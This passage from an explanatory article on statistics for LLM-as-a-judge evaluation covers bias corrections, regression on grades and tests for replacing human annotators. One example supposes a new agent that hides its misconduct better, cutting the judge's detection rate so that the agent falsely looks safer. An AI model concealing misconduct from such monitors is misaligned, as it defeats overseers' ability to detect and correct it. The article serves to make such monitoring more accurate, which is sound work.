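All these corrections assume that the human-labelled sample represents the outputs being graded, but they differ in which changes make them inaccurate. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen still works if the true rate changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose the share of bad transcripts rises from 2% to 10%. The judge from the first example now flags 12.5% of transcripts, and Rogan–Gladen returns 10%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels subtracts the old average error of 4.5 points and returns 8%.

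Neither method works with old labels if the judge's error rates have changed since those labels were collected. Suppose a new agent hides its misconduct better, and the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.40 while the true rate stays at 2%. The judge flags 5.7% of transcripts, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate using the old sensitivity is 0.9%. This is less than half the true rate, so the new agent wrongly appears safer than the old one, and the error can't be detected from the judge's grades alone.

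The correction can make a comparison between models worse. In the earlier example based on the HarmBench judge, two models each complied with half of all harmful requests, one in plain prose and one in stories. The judge flagged 55% of the first model's responses and 39% of the second's. Correcting both with the error rates for plain prose gives 50% and 26%. The false gap between the models grows from 16 points to 24 because the formula divides it by J, which is 0.66.

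Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions with known answers. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. But one of the judges, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead from that judge's grades:

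| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made a wrong answer much worse. Only the tuned method clearly identified the better model, and it overstated the lead. On maths, the shared correction gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 points, although the models were practically tied and the judge's J didn't differ significantly between them. So when two models are close, a difference in error rates that is too small to detect can still make the comparison misleading.

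Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models. This requires human labels for every model in the comparison, so reusing old labels saves much less work.

### What a regression on the grades can separate

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describe a way to look for such differences directly. They fit one regression to all the human and judge grades. With terms for the grader, the graded model, the combination of the two and the length of the response, it gives each response a hidden score:

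φ = constant + grader + model + (grader × model) + *k* × length.

Cutpoints *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on convert φ into a probability for each visible grade. The probability of a grade of *j* or lower is 1 / (1 + e^−(*c*ⱼ − φ)). On a three-point scale with cutpoints at −1 and 1, grades 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 27%, 46% and 27% when φ is 0. If a stricter judge lowers φ by 1, the probabilities become 50%, 38% and 12%.

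The regression is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each term. It can also group graders into people and judges, so that the estimate for a grader with few grades draws on data from others in the same group.

The grader term measures strictness, and the combined term shows whether a judge favours a particular model, such as its own. An agreement score mixes these effects with random error. In one of the paper's examples, most of the disagreement came from the judges being consistently stricter than people. Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which on its own would suggest that the grades were useless, but it rose substantially when Dubois and colleagues removed the difference in strictness.

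Longer responses may get higher grades because they are better, so the regression needs a grader × length term as well as a length term to detect a judge's bias. The added term measures whether length raises the judge's grades more than it raises human grades. All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show what the regression can detect but not how often real judges have these biases.

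### When may a judge stand in for an annotator?

Some researchers want to use a judge in place of one of several human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out each annotator in turn and tests whether the judge agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as the omitted one does, with an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The judge passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the annotators.

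That test requires the same people to grade every item. Omar and colleagues' AltRA-Test needs only three or more human grades per item, from anyone. A program repeatedly resamples the items, replaces one human grade on each with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may rise by at most 10%. If people have an alpha of 0.60, the judge passes if alpha stays above about 0.56 in at least 95% of the resamples.

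Across 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with the default prompt and in 95 when Omar and colleagues chose the best of five prompts for each judge. Some of that increase may be luck, because each judge had several chances to pass. About 100 items were often enough for the test, but 100 random transcripts would contain only about two cases of a behaviour that occurs 2% of the time. The test also can't detect errors that the judge and people both make.

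A judge that passes still needs a correction when its grades are used to compare models. In simulations, Arawjo (2026) found that significance tests on raw judge scores often indicate differences that don't exist (*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*). For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when the judge's agreement with people was "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small bias towards one model becomes statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

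Arawjo's software, evalstats, applies prediction-powered corrections to common significance tests and requires at least 15 human labels. That minimum is too low for rare behaviour. If 2% of transcripts are bad, a random sample of 15 has a 74% chance of including none of them. Arawjo also advises against using a judge whose squared correlation with human labels is below 0.2, and considers a judge worthwhile at 0.4 or above. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 has a squared correlation of 0.59 when 40% of transcripts are bad, but only 0.18 when 2% are.
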